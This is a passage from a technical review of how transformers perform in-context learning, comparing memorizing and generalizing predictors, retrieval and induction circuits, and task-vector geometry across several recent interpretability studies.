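$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{mem}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid S)\, T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}, \qquad P(k \mid S) \propto P_k(s_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}$$

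Here $P_k(s)$ is the share of time that chain $k$ spends in state $s$. The frequency memorizer replaces the likelihood with the product of $P_k(s_i)$ over all states in the sequence.

The pair generalizer ignores the training chains and counts. If the sequence has moved from $\mu$ to $\tau$ on $m_{\tau\mu}$ of the $n_\mu$ occasions when it left $\mu$, and there are $C$ possible states, then

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{gen}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + C}$$

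The added terms keep the estimate moderate when there are few observations. The frequency generalizer does the same with counts of single states.

The example sequence has six stays and two switches, so the sticky chain is $9^4 = 6{,}561$ times as likely to have produced it as the alternating chain. The four predictors give these probabilities that "a" comes next:

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability of "a" |
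|---|---|---|
| Frequency generalizer | (5 + 1) / (9 + 2) | 0.55 |
| Pair generalizer | (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Frequency memorizer | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Pair memorizer | Almost entirely the sticky chain | 0.90 |

The frequency memorizer does badly because both chains spend half their time in each state, so counting states can't tell them apart.

Now suppose the sequence came from a new chain, which stays in its current state 75% of the time. As the sequence gets longer, the pair generalizer's answer approaches 0.75. The pair memorizer's answer stays at 0.90, because the sticky chain is still the better match of its two chains. Under the stored-task reading, a model should fail this way on an unfamiliar task.

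On the training chains, memorizing has the advantage because identifying one of 128 known chains takes much less evidence than estimating a whole table of probabilities. With ten states in each chain, the ideal pair memorizer is close to its best performance after seeing about 100 states, while the pair generalizer needs about 10,000 to become comparable.

### The retrieval circuit and the induction circuit

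To find out how the transformers work, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. In models that memorize from pairs, the computation has four steps:

1. At each position, the first attention layer fetches the previous state.
2. The first layer's MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
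3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence.
4. The second layer's MLP combines the average with the current state and outputs probabilities for the next state.

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi$ a task vector. The formula has the same two stages as Hendel and colleagues' formula, with the average $\varphi$ corresponding to $\theta$ and the decoder $\psi$ corresponding to $f$.

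The encoding of pairs in step 2 must be non-linear. In the two-state example, let $\lambda$ be 1 when the two states match and −1 when they differ. The average of $\lambda$ is then about 0.8 for the sticky chain and −0.8 for the alternating chain. If the encoding instead added a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, which is the same for both chains.

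Models that generalize from pairs instead use an induction head, a circuit that mattered less than function-vector heads in ablations of larger language models. The first attention layer writes each state's identity onto the next position. The second layer attends to positions whose previous state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. In the example, the current state is "a", and the states that followed earlier occurrences of "a" are "a", "a", "b" and "a", so the head computes a frequency of 3/4 for "a".

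This circuit does not summarize the whole chain. If the current state were "b", the head would read different information from other positions. The transformer has therefore learned a new mapping in context without storing it in any single vector.

### What the averaged vector contains

Gibson and colleagues tested the retrieval circuit by patching. In a transformer trained on 128 chains, they saved the output of the second attention layer while the model read a sequence from chain B, then inserted it while the model read a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted using chain B's probabilities, starting from the current state in the chain A sequence. In the two-state example, inserting the alternating chain's vector after a sticky sequence that ends in "a" would lower the probability of another "a" from 0.9 to 0.1. Because the current state reaches the decoder by a separate route,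 the patch changes the task without erasing the query, unlike overwriting the whole hidden state at the last arrow.

They also estimated how much information the vector carries about which chain produced the sequence. Over training, this grew towards $\log_2 K$ bits, the maximum when the $K$ chains are equally likely (7 bits for 128 chains). This shows that the vector distinguishes the chains well, but a vector that recorded the raw pair frequencies would do so too. The limit is the same whatever else the vector holds, because the estimate covers only which chain produced the sequence.

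To separate these possibilities, they trained linear decoders to read two things from the vector, the identity of the chain and the pair frequencies in the sequence. They compared the results with vectors built specifically for each purpose, using a rescaled loss:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{built for this}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{built for the other}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{built for this}}}$$

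A value of 0 means the information is as easy to read as it is from a vector built to carry it, and a value of 1 means it is only as easy to read as it is from a vector built to carry the other kind of information. The pair frequencies scored above 1 in every model tested, whereas the chain's identity scored below 1 as long as there weren't too many chains for the model's size.

Gibson and colleagues conclude that the vector encodes the posterior, $P(k \mid S)$, the probability that each stored chain produced the sequence. This strongly supports the stored-task reading in these models, although the vector is closer to a weighted list of candidate chains than to a label for one chain. The vector could still hold pair frequencies in a nonlinear form that a linear decoder would miss. But if the model were using those frequencies as parameters, it should also predict well on new chains, and in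 this phase it doesn't.

### How many tasks it takes to generalize

Whether a transformer ends up with the retrieval circuit or the induction circuit depends on the number of training chains. At the start of training, all the models predict from the frequencies of single states. What happens next varies:

| Training chains | Later in training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes, first from frequencies and gradually from pairs |
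| Between about 94 and 7,000 | Generalizes from pairs, then slowly turns to memorizing |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalizes from pairs, and should continue to do so |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. As soon as one circuit predicts better, the model gives it more weight in the output, and the other circuit gets a weaker training signal. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some developed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

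They confirmed this explanation by changing how fast the network learned the induction circuit relative to how fast it memorized. When they slowed the learning of one part of the induction circuit by a factor of ten, the threshold roughly doubled. A limit on the network's capacity would not explain this, because the network could still represent exactly the same functions. When they sped up memorizing by giving the second MLP the true identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

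Capacity does seem to explain the upper threshold. Gibson and colleagues measured how long models generalized before memorizing took over, found that this time grew steeply with the number of chains, and fitted a curve that goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. They did not observe a model that failed to memorize at that number. A separate estimate came from the share of chains that a model memorizes, which starts to fall beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000 if the decline continued in a straight line. The two estimates agree reasonably well for extrapolations of this kind.

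In a simplified version of the retrieval circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains it could usefully memorize by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. A larger task vector let the circuit memorize more chains. The limit therefore seems to come from storing and looking up thousands of transition tables rather than from identifying the chain. Both thresholds were measured in small networks on chains with ten states, so they don't show how many tasks a language model can store.

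#### The same pattern with other tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar division in three other settings, two of which were linear regression and classification. In the third, each task is an urn with its own mixture of balls, and the model predicts the next ball drawn. A memorizing predictor compares the draws with the urns from training, while a generalizing predictor counts the balls drawn. In all three settings, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. Models trained on an intermediate number generalized first and memorized later.

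Transformers can generalize before they memorize, even though memorizing gives a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Storing many tasks is more complex than learning the general rule, so the model uses the general rule until it has seen enough data for the extra accuracy to outweigh the added complexity. Their formula for this has three free parameters and treats the model's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. It matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training. This fit doesn't establish the cause, though, and the experiments that sped up or slowed down one circuit are better evidence about what happens near the lower threshold.

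Generalization depends on more than the number of training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) used linear tasks, each defined by a direction in space, and drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole of a sphere. The models did well on tasks near the opposite pole only once the cap extended about 120° from its centre, whatever the number of dimensions. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a model that learned to generalize from a single chain, using a coding scheme that permutes the symbols for the states. Presumably, this works because the model can't memorize the chain as one fixed table when its symbols keep changing.

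Theoretical models also reproduce the shift. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a sharp transition from memorizing to generalizing in a transformer with linear attention, at a point that doesn't depend on the test tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training on few prompts brings the training error close to zero while the test error rises.

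The same network can retrieve stored tasks or infer new mappings, depending on its training data and when training stops, so the two readings need not be rival theories of transformers in general. A language model could well do both, because its training data contains some tasks millions of times and others only once or twice.

### When the retrieval circuit infers a new mapping

Gibson and colleagues show that an averaged task vector doesn't always indicate retrieval, and that a model can predict a new mapping without an induction head. Their stripped-down circuit encodes pairs, averages them and decodes the result, and it cannot form an induction head. When trained on a very large number of chains, it predicted new chains almost as well as the ideal pair generalizer. This required a vector with at least about $C^2 = 100$ dimensions, one for each possible pair of states.

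The two-state example shows how one vector can serve both purposes. With the encoding used above, "a a a b b b b a a" gives an average of $(6 - 2)/8 = 0.5$. A decoder that knows only the two stored chains will treat 0.5 as a noisy version of 0.8, choose the sticky chain and answer 0.90. A different decoder could turn the same number directly into a probability of staying, $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$, which is correct for the new chain. In the first case the number is an index, and in the second it is a parameter. (One number is enough here because each chain has the same chance of staying in "a" as in "b".)

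When trained on few chains, the stripped-down circuit memorized them instead of generalizing, even when its vector was large enough to hold every transition probability. The full transformer behaved the same way when Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to average evenly, which rules out an induction head. With about 100 dimensions, it still either memorized or generalized, depending on the number of chains.

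So finding a task vector doesn't prove that the model is retrieving a stored task. Patching in the vector of a training chain can't show whether it is, since both decoders would follow that chain. Telling the decoders apart requires a chain from outside the training set.

Language models have thousands of dimensions and very varied training data, and both conditions favoured generalizing in these experiments. This is a reason not to assume by default that language models retrieve stored tasks, although a natural task such as translation would need far more than 100 numbers to specify.

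### Vectors for functions that nobody could store

Linear regression allows a more direct test of the new-mapping interpretation. As in the regression prompts that Kwon and colleagues used, each output is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The weights are random, so no model can have stored every possible set of weights.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trained a three-layer transformer on prompts of this kind with six weights. It took the hidden state at the output of a demonstration, before the query, and inserted it into a prompt with only a placeholder and a new input. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a prediction that uses no information about the task. No usable vector formed when an extra token separated each input from its output, like the arrow in the language-model prompts.

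The vector seems to have recorded more than which of the six overlapping clusters the weights came from. If each weight varies around its cluster's centre with variance $\sigma^2$, a model that knew only the cluster would have an expected squared error of at least $6\sigma^2$. This is 1.5 for the stated variance of 1/4, or 0.375 if 1/4 was actually the standard deviation, which fits the reported baseline of 1.2 better. Either way, an error of 0.25 requires some information about the individual weights. This is modest evidence that a vector can hold the parameters of a function the model has just inferred.

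However, the vectors became less distinct as the researchers added layers, and in an eight-layer model trained in the ordinary way, a patched vector did little better than chance. The deeper model could still learn functions in context, but it seems to have spread the information over several layers, so that no single vector contained enough of it.

The researchers then changed the training objective to make a vector form at a chosen layer. For each demonstration, they added a second term to the loss:

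$$\underbrace{\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big)}_{\text{answer from the demonstrations}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, \tau),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)}_{\text{answer from the vector alone}}$$

Here $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ demonstrations and a query, $z$ is the placeholder, and $\tau$ is the hidden state taken from the demonstrations. The second term penalises the model whenever $\tau$ isn't enough to answer a new query. With this training, patched performance in the eight-layer model came close to in-context performance, except when the vector had to form in the earliest layers. In-context performance did not fall, and it improved on some unusual prompts. In one test, models with strong vectors adapted better when the task changed after a few demonstrations.

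With the extra loss, a transformer can learn to pack a new function into one vector. This doesn't show that language models do so, because nothing in ordinary training requires it. The method also worked on a task with only nine possible functions, $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$ with three choices each for $a$ and $b$, and a model could easily store all nine and use the vector to pick one.

#### Learning how much each head contributes

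Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, looked for regression functions in attention heads. Function vectors, which add up a few heads with equal weights, helped only a little on linear functions, and another steering method made the errors worse. Saglam and colleagues instead gave every head its own coefficient and built one vector per layer:

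$$v_\ell^f = \sum_{j} \omega_{\ell,j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell,j}^f$$

The term $\bar{a}_{\ell,j}^f$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompts that demonstrate the function $f$. The coefficients $\omega_{\ell,j}$ are the same for every function of a given type, and gradient descent fits them while the model stays frozen. The transformer had 12 layers of eight heads, so there are 96 coefficients.

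The researchers needed a setting where the model could not already solve the task. Shuffling the outputs, as Todd and colleagues did with words, doesn't suit regression, so the researchers used prompts longer than any the model had seen in training. The model had never learned to use those later positions, and its errors rose. Adding the learned vectors reduced the error to about its level at the longest trained length. Ordinary fine-tuning of about 196,000 parameters did not notably reduce it.

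Each function had freshly drawn weights, which 96 shared coefficients can't store, so any information the vector carries about a particular function has to come from the heads' outputs. If the vector does carry such information, this result strongly supports the new-mapping reading. But the long prompts still contained all the demonstrations, so the vector may mainly have corrected for the unfamiliar positions, after which the model could infer the function from the demonstrations as usual. Inserting the vector for one function into a prompt that demonstrates another, or into one with no demonstrations, would show whether it carries the function.

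### Separate vectors for separate procedures

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used regression tasks in which each input had 16 numbers, divided into four groups of four. In any one prompt, only the numbers in one group affected the output, and their weights were random. A model can store the four groups, but it has to infer the weights anew for each prompt. Without noise, a model that identifies the group needs four examples to work out the weights, while one that doesn't may need as many as 16.

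Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on these prompts and tracked the hidden states in layer 5. At first, the hidden states for all the prompts were mixed together, and the model behaved as if any of the 16 numbers might matter. Then the hidden states for one group of prompts formed a separate cluster, and the error on that group dropped abruptly. Later the other three groups separated as well, and the model learned the best possible method for all four. The distinct hidden states and the specialised methods developed at the same time.

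Patching supported the connection. After training, replacing the layer 5 activation with the average for the correct group reduced the error, and using any other group's average raised it sharply. Before the last three groups had separated, swapping their averages did not increase the error.

In this model, the transferable vectors act much more like an index to four learned procedures than like parameters. Averaging over many prompts from the same group preserves the information about which group it is but loses the random weights, which have a mean of zero. Inserting the average still improved the predictions, so the model must have got the weights from the demonstrations by another route. A single in-context answer can therefore depend on both retrieving a learned procedure and inferring new weights.

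Separate vectors didn't always form. When Han and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of regression types, such as linear functions and functions with a bend at zero, it learned most of them, but the hidden states for different types overlapped. It also used the same attention heads for the types it had learned, probably because one procedure works for all of them and the model doesn't need to distinguish them. Groups of tasks that shared some of their numbers also remained partly mixed. Clear clusters in a language model may therefore show where it switches between procedures, and a lack of clusters doesn't mean that it has learned nothing from the demonstrations.

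Han and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They measured how often a hidden state's ten nearest neighbours came mostly from prompts for the same task, which they call task decodability. In OLMo-7B, this rose together with in-context accuracy over the course of pretraining, though gradually and without the sudden drops in error of the small model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they then tried to improve either the early layers, where the task becomes readable, or the late layers, which should carry it out:

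| | Part-of-speech tasks: decodability, accuracy | Bitwise operations: decodability, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68, 25.5% | 0.43, 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95, 69.4% | 0.85, 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68, 33.9% | 0.43, 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97, 34.4% | 0.90, 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers helped most, which suggests that the original model often failed because it hadn't identified the task. But the last row shows that identifying the task isn't enough for high accuracy. On the part-of-speech tasks, a better prompt made the task slightly more decodable than fine-tuning the early layers did, yet accuracy was only half as high. Fine-tuning also trains the model on the tasks, so some of the gain may come from new procedures in the early layers rather than from better selection among procedures the model already had.

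## Comparing where trained and new tasks appear in the hidden state

Gibson and colleagues described retrieval and induction circuits that competed during training. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers that retrieve a few common tasks and also infer new ones, so the hidden states for the two kinds of task can be compared. If the vectors of the trained tasks are an index to stored procedures, a new task should need something other than a mixture of those vectors.

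The experiments used three kinds of sequence: rolls of a biased die, noisy linear regression, and Markov chains. The dice and Markov models had six layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, and the regression model had 16 layers.

### A task vector as a centred average

Yan and colleagues define a task vector as an average over many sequences. Let $\bar{h}_k$ be the mean hidden state late in sequences from task $k$. With $K$ tasks, the task vector is

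$$\theta_k = \bar{h}_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{h}_j$$

Subtracting the overall mean removes what all the tasks share, so the vectors add up to zero. Yan and colleagues then model the hidden state at position $t$ as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position, and $\nu_{s_t}$ is the contribution of the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are at least zero and add up to 1. If the model retrieves stored tasks by Bayes' rule, each weight should equal the probability that task $k$ produced the sequence so far.

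To see how the weights should behave, take the sticky and alternating chains from the previous section and add a random chain, which stays in its current state half the time. Suppose that the task vectors of the sticky, random and alternating chains are $(2, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the corners of a triangle. If the chains are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

| Sequence so far | Sticky | Random | Alternating | Task part of the hidden state |
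|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, 0) |
| a a | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | (0.80, 0.27) |
| a a a a | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.00 | (1.56, 0.15) |
| a a a a b | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.01 | (0.60, 0.45) |
| a a a a b b b b b b | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | (1.87, 0.04) |

The hidden state starts at the centre of the triangle and moves towards the sticky chain's corner. The one switch moves it back towards the random chain, and the five stays that follow take it most of the way to the sticky corner. At that point the model should predict another "b" with probability $0.96 \times 0.9 + 0.04 \times 0.5 \approx 0.88$.

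### Testing whether the weights follow the evidence

In models trained on three tasks, the task and the current token together explained at least 91% of the variation in hidden states at the end of the sequence, in every layer and all three experiments. Yan and colleagues then fitted the weights to individual hidden states and compared the fitted weights with the true posterior, which they could calculate because they had generated the data.

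In a middle layer of the Markov model, the weights predicted the posterior on held-out positions with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and the largest weight belonged to the most probable chain at nearly every position. With random vectors of the same length, the $R^2$ was 0.16 and the largest weight belonged to the most probable chain 72% of the time. A clustering method that did not use the task labels found essentially the same three vectors, so the labels did not create the pattern.

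The description no longer holds in the last layers of the Markov and regression models, where the hidden state increasingly represents the next-token prediction and the effect of the task depends heavily on the current token. This is another reason to extract task vectors from middle layers.

To find out whether later layers use the weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden state with a randomly chosen mixture of the three vectors and left everything else alone. If the later layers treat the weights as probabilities, the output should match the corresponding mixture of the three chains' predictions. They measured the mismatch as a KL divergence:

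| Intervention in the Markov model | Mismatch with the target mixture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Mixture of the three task vectors | 0.062 |
| Only the most heavily weighted task | 0.092 |
| Mixture with two of the vectors swapped | 0.143 |
| Mixture with all three assigned to the wrong tasks | 0.198 |
| Mixture of random vectors of the same length | 0.223 |

The swapped and reassigned vectors lie in exactly the same plane as the correct ones, but the intervention works best when each corner of the triangle represents the right task, so changing the hidden state within that plane isn't enough. The wrong corners still did somewhat better than no intervention, probably because the unmodified model assigns high probability to one chain, while a random target usually mixes several. Any point nearer the centre of the triangle would then reduce the average mismatch.

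The comparison with the single most likely task shows that the later layers respond to intermediate weights as well as the corners. This supports a graded version of the stored-task reading, in which the vector encodes how probable each stored task is. Gibson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by decoding, and steering adds causal evidence. But a model trained on only three chains has nothing else to retrieve, so the experiment shows how retrieval works in such a model but doesn't show how common retrieval is.

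### Why accurate inference needs more than a small subspace

Yan and colleagues wanted both kinds of behaviour in one model, so they drew 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 rare ones. They tested on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. As in the earlier experiments, the models retrieved when there were few rare tasks and inferred each task from its sequence when there were many.

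Adding rare tasks to a fixed 10% share also leaves less data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per task constant, the Markov models kept retrieving with up to 256 rare tasks. Widening the hidden state from 32 to 512 dimensions only raised the number of rare tasks at which the switch occurred, from about 32 to about 390. They conclude that data per task drives the switch, not the number of tasks. One of their own runs makes me doubt that they can rule out the number of tasks.

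When 1,024 rare tasks shared 80% of the data, each task got as much data as when 128 tasks shared 10%. The model trained with 1,024 rare tasks had switched decisively to inference, whereas models of that width normally switch at slightly more than 128 tasks. So the number of tasks seems to matter too, although the common tasks also received much less data in the 1,024-task run.

The three task vectors sum to zero, so they span at most a plane. Yan and colleagues prove that a model cannot make accurate predictions on a much more varied family of tasks if the hidden states for all those tasks stay close to such a small subspace.

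The proof counts how many distinguishable points fit in the subspace. Different tasks require different predictions, and if the later layers respond smoothly, two hidden states can lead to clearly different predictions only when they are some distance apart. In a chain with eight states, the transition probabilities out of one state have seven free values, because the eight must sum to 1. With ten distinguishable levels for each value, the tasks need around 10 million separate positions. A plane with ten levels in each direction has room for only 100, so most of the hidden states must lie off it.

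The argument does not work in the two-state example, where one number describes each chain. A mixture of 0.625 sticky and 0.375 random gives exactly a 75% chance of staying, so a point in the triangle can represent that new chain. The argument is also weaker if the predictions are inaccurate or if later layers are very sensitive to tiny differences. It shows only that some hidden states must lie outside the plane, not that they leave it at a right angle.

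The new test tasks come from the same family as the training tasks. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear attention model trained on regression tasks can handle unseen weights that combine directions from its training tasks, even if those combinations had zero probability in training. For weights outside the span of those directions, the model makes errors that depend on the angle between the weights and the span. Success on new tasks from the same family is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of tasks.

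### Removing each part of the hidden state

As the number of rare tasks grew, the hidden states for new tasks overlapped less with the plane of the common tasks, until they were nearly orthogonal to it. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model represents new and common tasks separately. In 128 dimensions, a random direction has on average $2/128$, or 1.6%, of its squared length in any given plane, so a direction unrelated to the tasks would also look nearly orthogonal.

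Yan and colleagues therefore looked for the directions that mattered most for predicting new chains and followed them through training. Early on, these directions overlapped with the task plane by five to nine times the chance level. The overlap then fell to chance as the model learned to handle new chains, which suggests that the separation was not accidental.

They then intervened on each part separately. For the task subspace, they subtracted a multiple of the component that lies in the plane. For the other part, they searched outside the plane for a few directions whose suppression did the most damage on rare tasks, and suppressed those. They measured the cost as a share of the in-context gain, which is the amount by which context reduces the model's loss:

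| Experiment | Task subspace, trained tasks | Task subspace, new tasks | Other subspace, trained tasks | Other subspace, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | nearly 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions outside the plane reduced performance by 3% or less. Each intervention damages one ability and leaves the other largely intact (a double dissociation), so neither result can come from one ability being more fragile than the other.

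If an intervention removes more than 100% of the gain from context, the model does worse than it would with no context. Suppose that context normally reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, a gain of 0.5. Removing 132% of that gain raises the loss by 0.66, to 2.16. This can happen because Yan and colleagues subtracted 2.5 times the task component in the Markov model, which reverses the component rather than deleting it. In the triangle example, the sticky corner at $(2, 0)$ would move to $(-3, 0)$, well beyond the opposite side. In the later layers, that position acts as strong evidence against the sticky chain. The 132% therefore includes the harm from adding misleading information as well as from removing correct information.

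The method also favours the dissociation somewhat, because the search for the second set of directions excluded the task plane and most directions that encode the current token, which gives the trained tasks some protection. However, the search used no data from the common tasks, so it did not select directions for leaving those tasks intact. When Yan and colleagues searched without restricting the directions, the directions that mattered most for new chains were still no closer to the task plane than expected by chance from layer 2 onwards (counting from 0). The dissociation also held in the dice and Markov experiments with three new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance. It disappeared in the last layer, where both kinds of task contribute to the same output.

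The task plane also contains some information about new tasks. A new chain's transition frequencies predicted the position of its hidden state in the plane with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The model apparently represents which trained chains the new one resembles, although it relies mostly on other directions for its predictions.

#### What the second subspace contains

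In Yan and colleagues' results, the second subspace seems to hold the answer to the current query rather than a reusable description of the new task. A reusable description would have given the new-mapping reading much stronger support. In the last layer of the Markov model, the best predictor of the subspace's contents was how often each state had followed the current state. In the regression model, it was the predicted output for the current input, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 at layer 12, while the estimated regression weights explained almost nothing.

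If these directions hold only the current answer, patching them into a prompt with another query would transfer that answer rather than the rule. Holding only the answer would also fit the induction circuit in the previous section, which looks up what it needs for each query. But the regression search used just two directions, so the weights could be elsewhere. In the first three layers of the Markov model, the frequencies explained at most 4% of what the important directions contained, and the rest is unknown. The dissociation shows that the model handles new tasks through a separate part of the hidden state, but it doesn't show that this part contains a task vector for them.

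### When the hidden state keeps the whole history

Averaging hidden states by task makes sense only if, late in a sequence, the task and a few recent tokens nearly determine the hidden state. For an ordinary Markov chain, the task and the current token are enough. In chains whose next state depends on the last ten states, the task and the current token left 90% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained, while the task and the last ten tokens left only 8%. The method can therefore handle longer dependence if the researcher knows how many recent tokens to include.

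It fails on balanced brackets, where the dependence has no fixed length. For each task, Yan and colleagues scattered a particular string of 20 brackets among random tokens. The number of brackets still open is a natural compact summary of the string so far. The beginnings "(()" and "()(" both leave one open, so a model that kept only this number would give them the same hidden state.

The model's hidden state encoded much more than the number of open brackets. Depending on the layer, that number left 58 to 84% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left only 2 to 4%. A classifier could tell apart the 35 possible seven-bracket beginnings with 98.6% accuracy.

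In a case like this, the average hidden state for a task mixes states from many points in its string and may resemble none of them. The weights on such averages can no longer be sensibly interpreted as probabilities, and inserting an average would not reliably let the model continue the string.

I am less sure that brackets show a failure to summarise. Each task is one fixed string, so working out which strings are still possible takes the full beginning, not just the number of open brackets. The model may therefore need to keep the beginning to identify the task. Either way, a method that assumes one stable vector per task would miss what the model is doing. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text allow a compact summary.

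### Word tasks and unnatural variants in language models

Yan and colleagues also looked for the two-part pattern in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They built task vectors for 12 of the word tasks that Todd and colleagues had used, such as antonyms and English to French, and paired each task with an unnatural variant. Four variants changed the input word, for example by doubling it ("run → runrun") or capitalising its last letter ("cat → caT"). The other eight spelled the normal answer backwards or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

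Each prompt had 20 demonstrations. For each model, they chose the layer where the task vectors best described new prompts for the word tasks, then measured how much of the variation in hidden states lay in the task subspace. As a baseline, they did the same for ordinary prose:

| $R^2$ in the task subspace | Word tasks | Unnatural variants | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
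| The other 11 models | 0.51 to 0.67 | −0.05 to 0.12 | −0.12 to 0.05 |

(The value is negative when the fit is worse than simply using the average hidden state.)

In 11 models, the variants overlapped with the task subspace little more than prose did. The exception is Gemma-3-4B, whose hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input, which raises the overlap for word tasks, variants and prose alike. Its word tasks still overlap by 0.32 more than prose does, but its variants by only about 0.03 more, so the high baseline may partly explain the exception. However, the variants stayed near the centre of the triangle in the other models' plots but not in Gemma-3-4B's, and Yan and colleagues offer no explanation.

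The weights behaved much as they had in the small models. In a set of five word tasks, the largest weight was on the right task about as often as expected by chance after one demonstration, and at least 97% of the time after four. After 20 demonstrations, the average weight on the right task was 0.94 to 0.96, while the largest weight for a variant was 0.37 to 0.51.

This part of the study is observational. Yan and colleagues did not remove or replace either part of the hidden state in a pretrained model, so they did not test whether the double dissociation also occurs there. Low overlap is even weaker evidence here than in the small models, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 0.3% of its squared length in a given 12-dimensional subspace.

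Low overlap also may not mean that a task is unfamiliar. The researchers built the subspace from the 12 word tasks, so prompts for those tasks will naturally fit it better than other prompts. One of the variants counted as a new task was giving the first letter of a word, which surely isn't new to a language model. The comparison needs a control with a familiar task left out of the subspace, such as English to Italian. If the hidden states for that task also had little overlap with the subspace, the measure would show only that a task was not among the 12.

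A high weight doesn't guarantee good performance either. In Llama 3 8B, the weights identified the word tasks perfectly after 20 demonstrations, but the model's median accuracy on the 12 tasks was 8%. Accuracy that low suggests a problem with the scoring, which checked only the first token of each answer. If the scoring was sound, the model identified tasks it mostly couldn't do.

In another test, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first-person statements typical of one of three personas: psychopathic, agreeable or interested in science. As the number of psychopathic statements rose from 0 to 128, the weight on the psychopathic persona rose from 0.33 to 0.95. When they mixed psychopathic and scientific statements, the weight tracked the proportion almost linearly (correlation of 0.985).

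They take this as a sign of graded belief, but a posterior over which single persona wrote the statements should not be linear in the proportion of statements from each persona. Suppose each statement favours its own persona by 3 to 1. With 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones, the odds for the psychopathic persona would be $3^{16}$, or about 43 million to 1, so its weight should be almost exactly 1. A weight that follows the proportion looks more like an average over the statements, or a belief that the speaker is a mixture of both personas.

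A group of features can fill out a triangle even if the position within it adds no useful information, so the triangular shape is not proof of stored tasks or of Bayesian belief. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for such shapes and found 13 candidates. Positions near the corners had a highly significant predictive advantage over individual features in only three candidates, and positions in the interior had one in four.

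Interventions are possible in larger models, however. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, in which unseen states generate the tokens. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those processes are unlikely to appear in the language models' training data. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of the unseen states with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. Patching and steering within the directions the probes found kept predictions about as good as normal, while inserting an unrelated set of probabilities made them much worse.

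The probabilities in that study are for the current state of one process, not for which of several tasks the model is doing, and the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 tokens before their predictions settled. Still, the models formed and used an organised set of probabilities for processes they had probably never seen. The corners of such a shape can therefore represent states that a model has inferred from its context, so finding the shape in a language model doesn't show that the corners are stored tasks.

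## Choosing and running tests on unfamiliar tasks in language models

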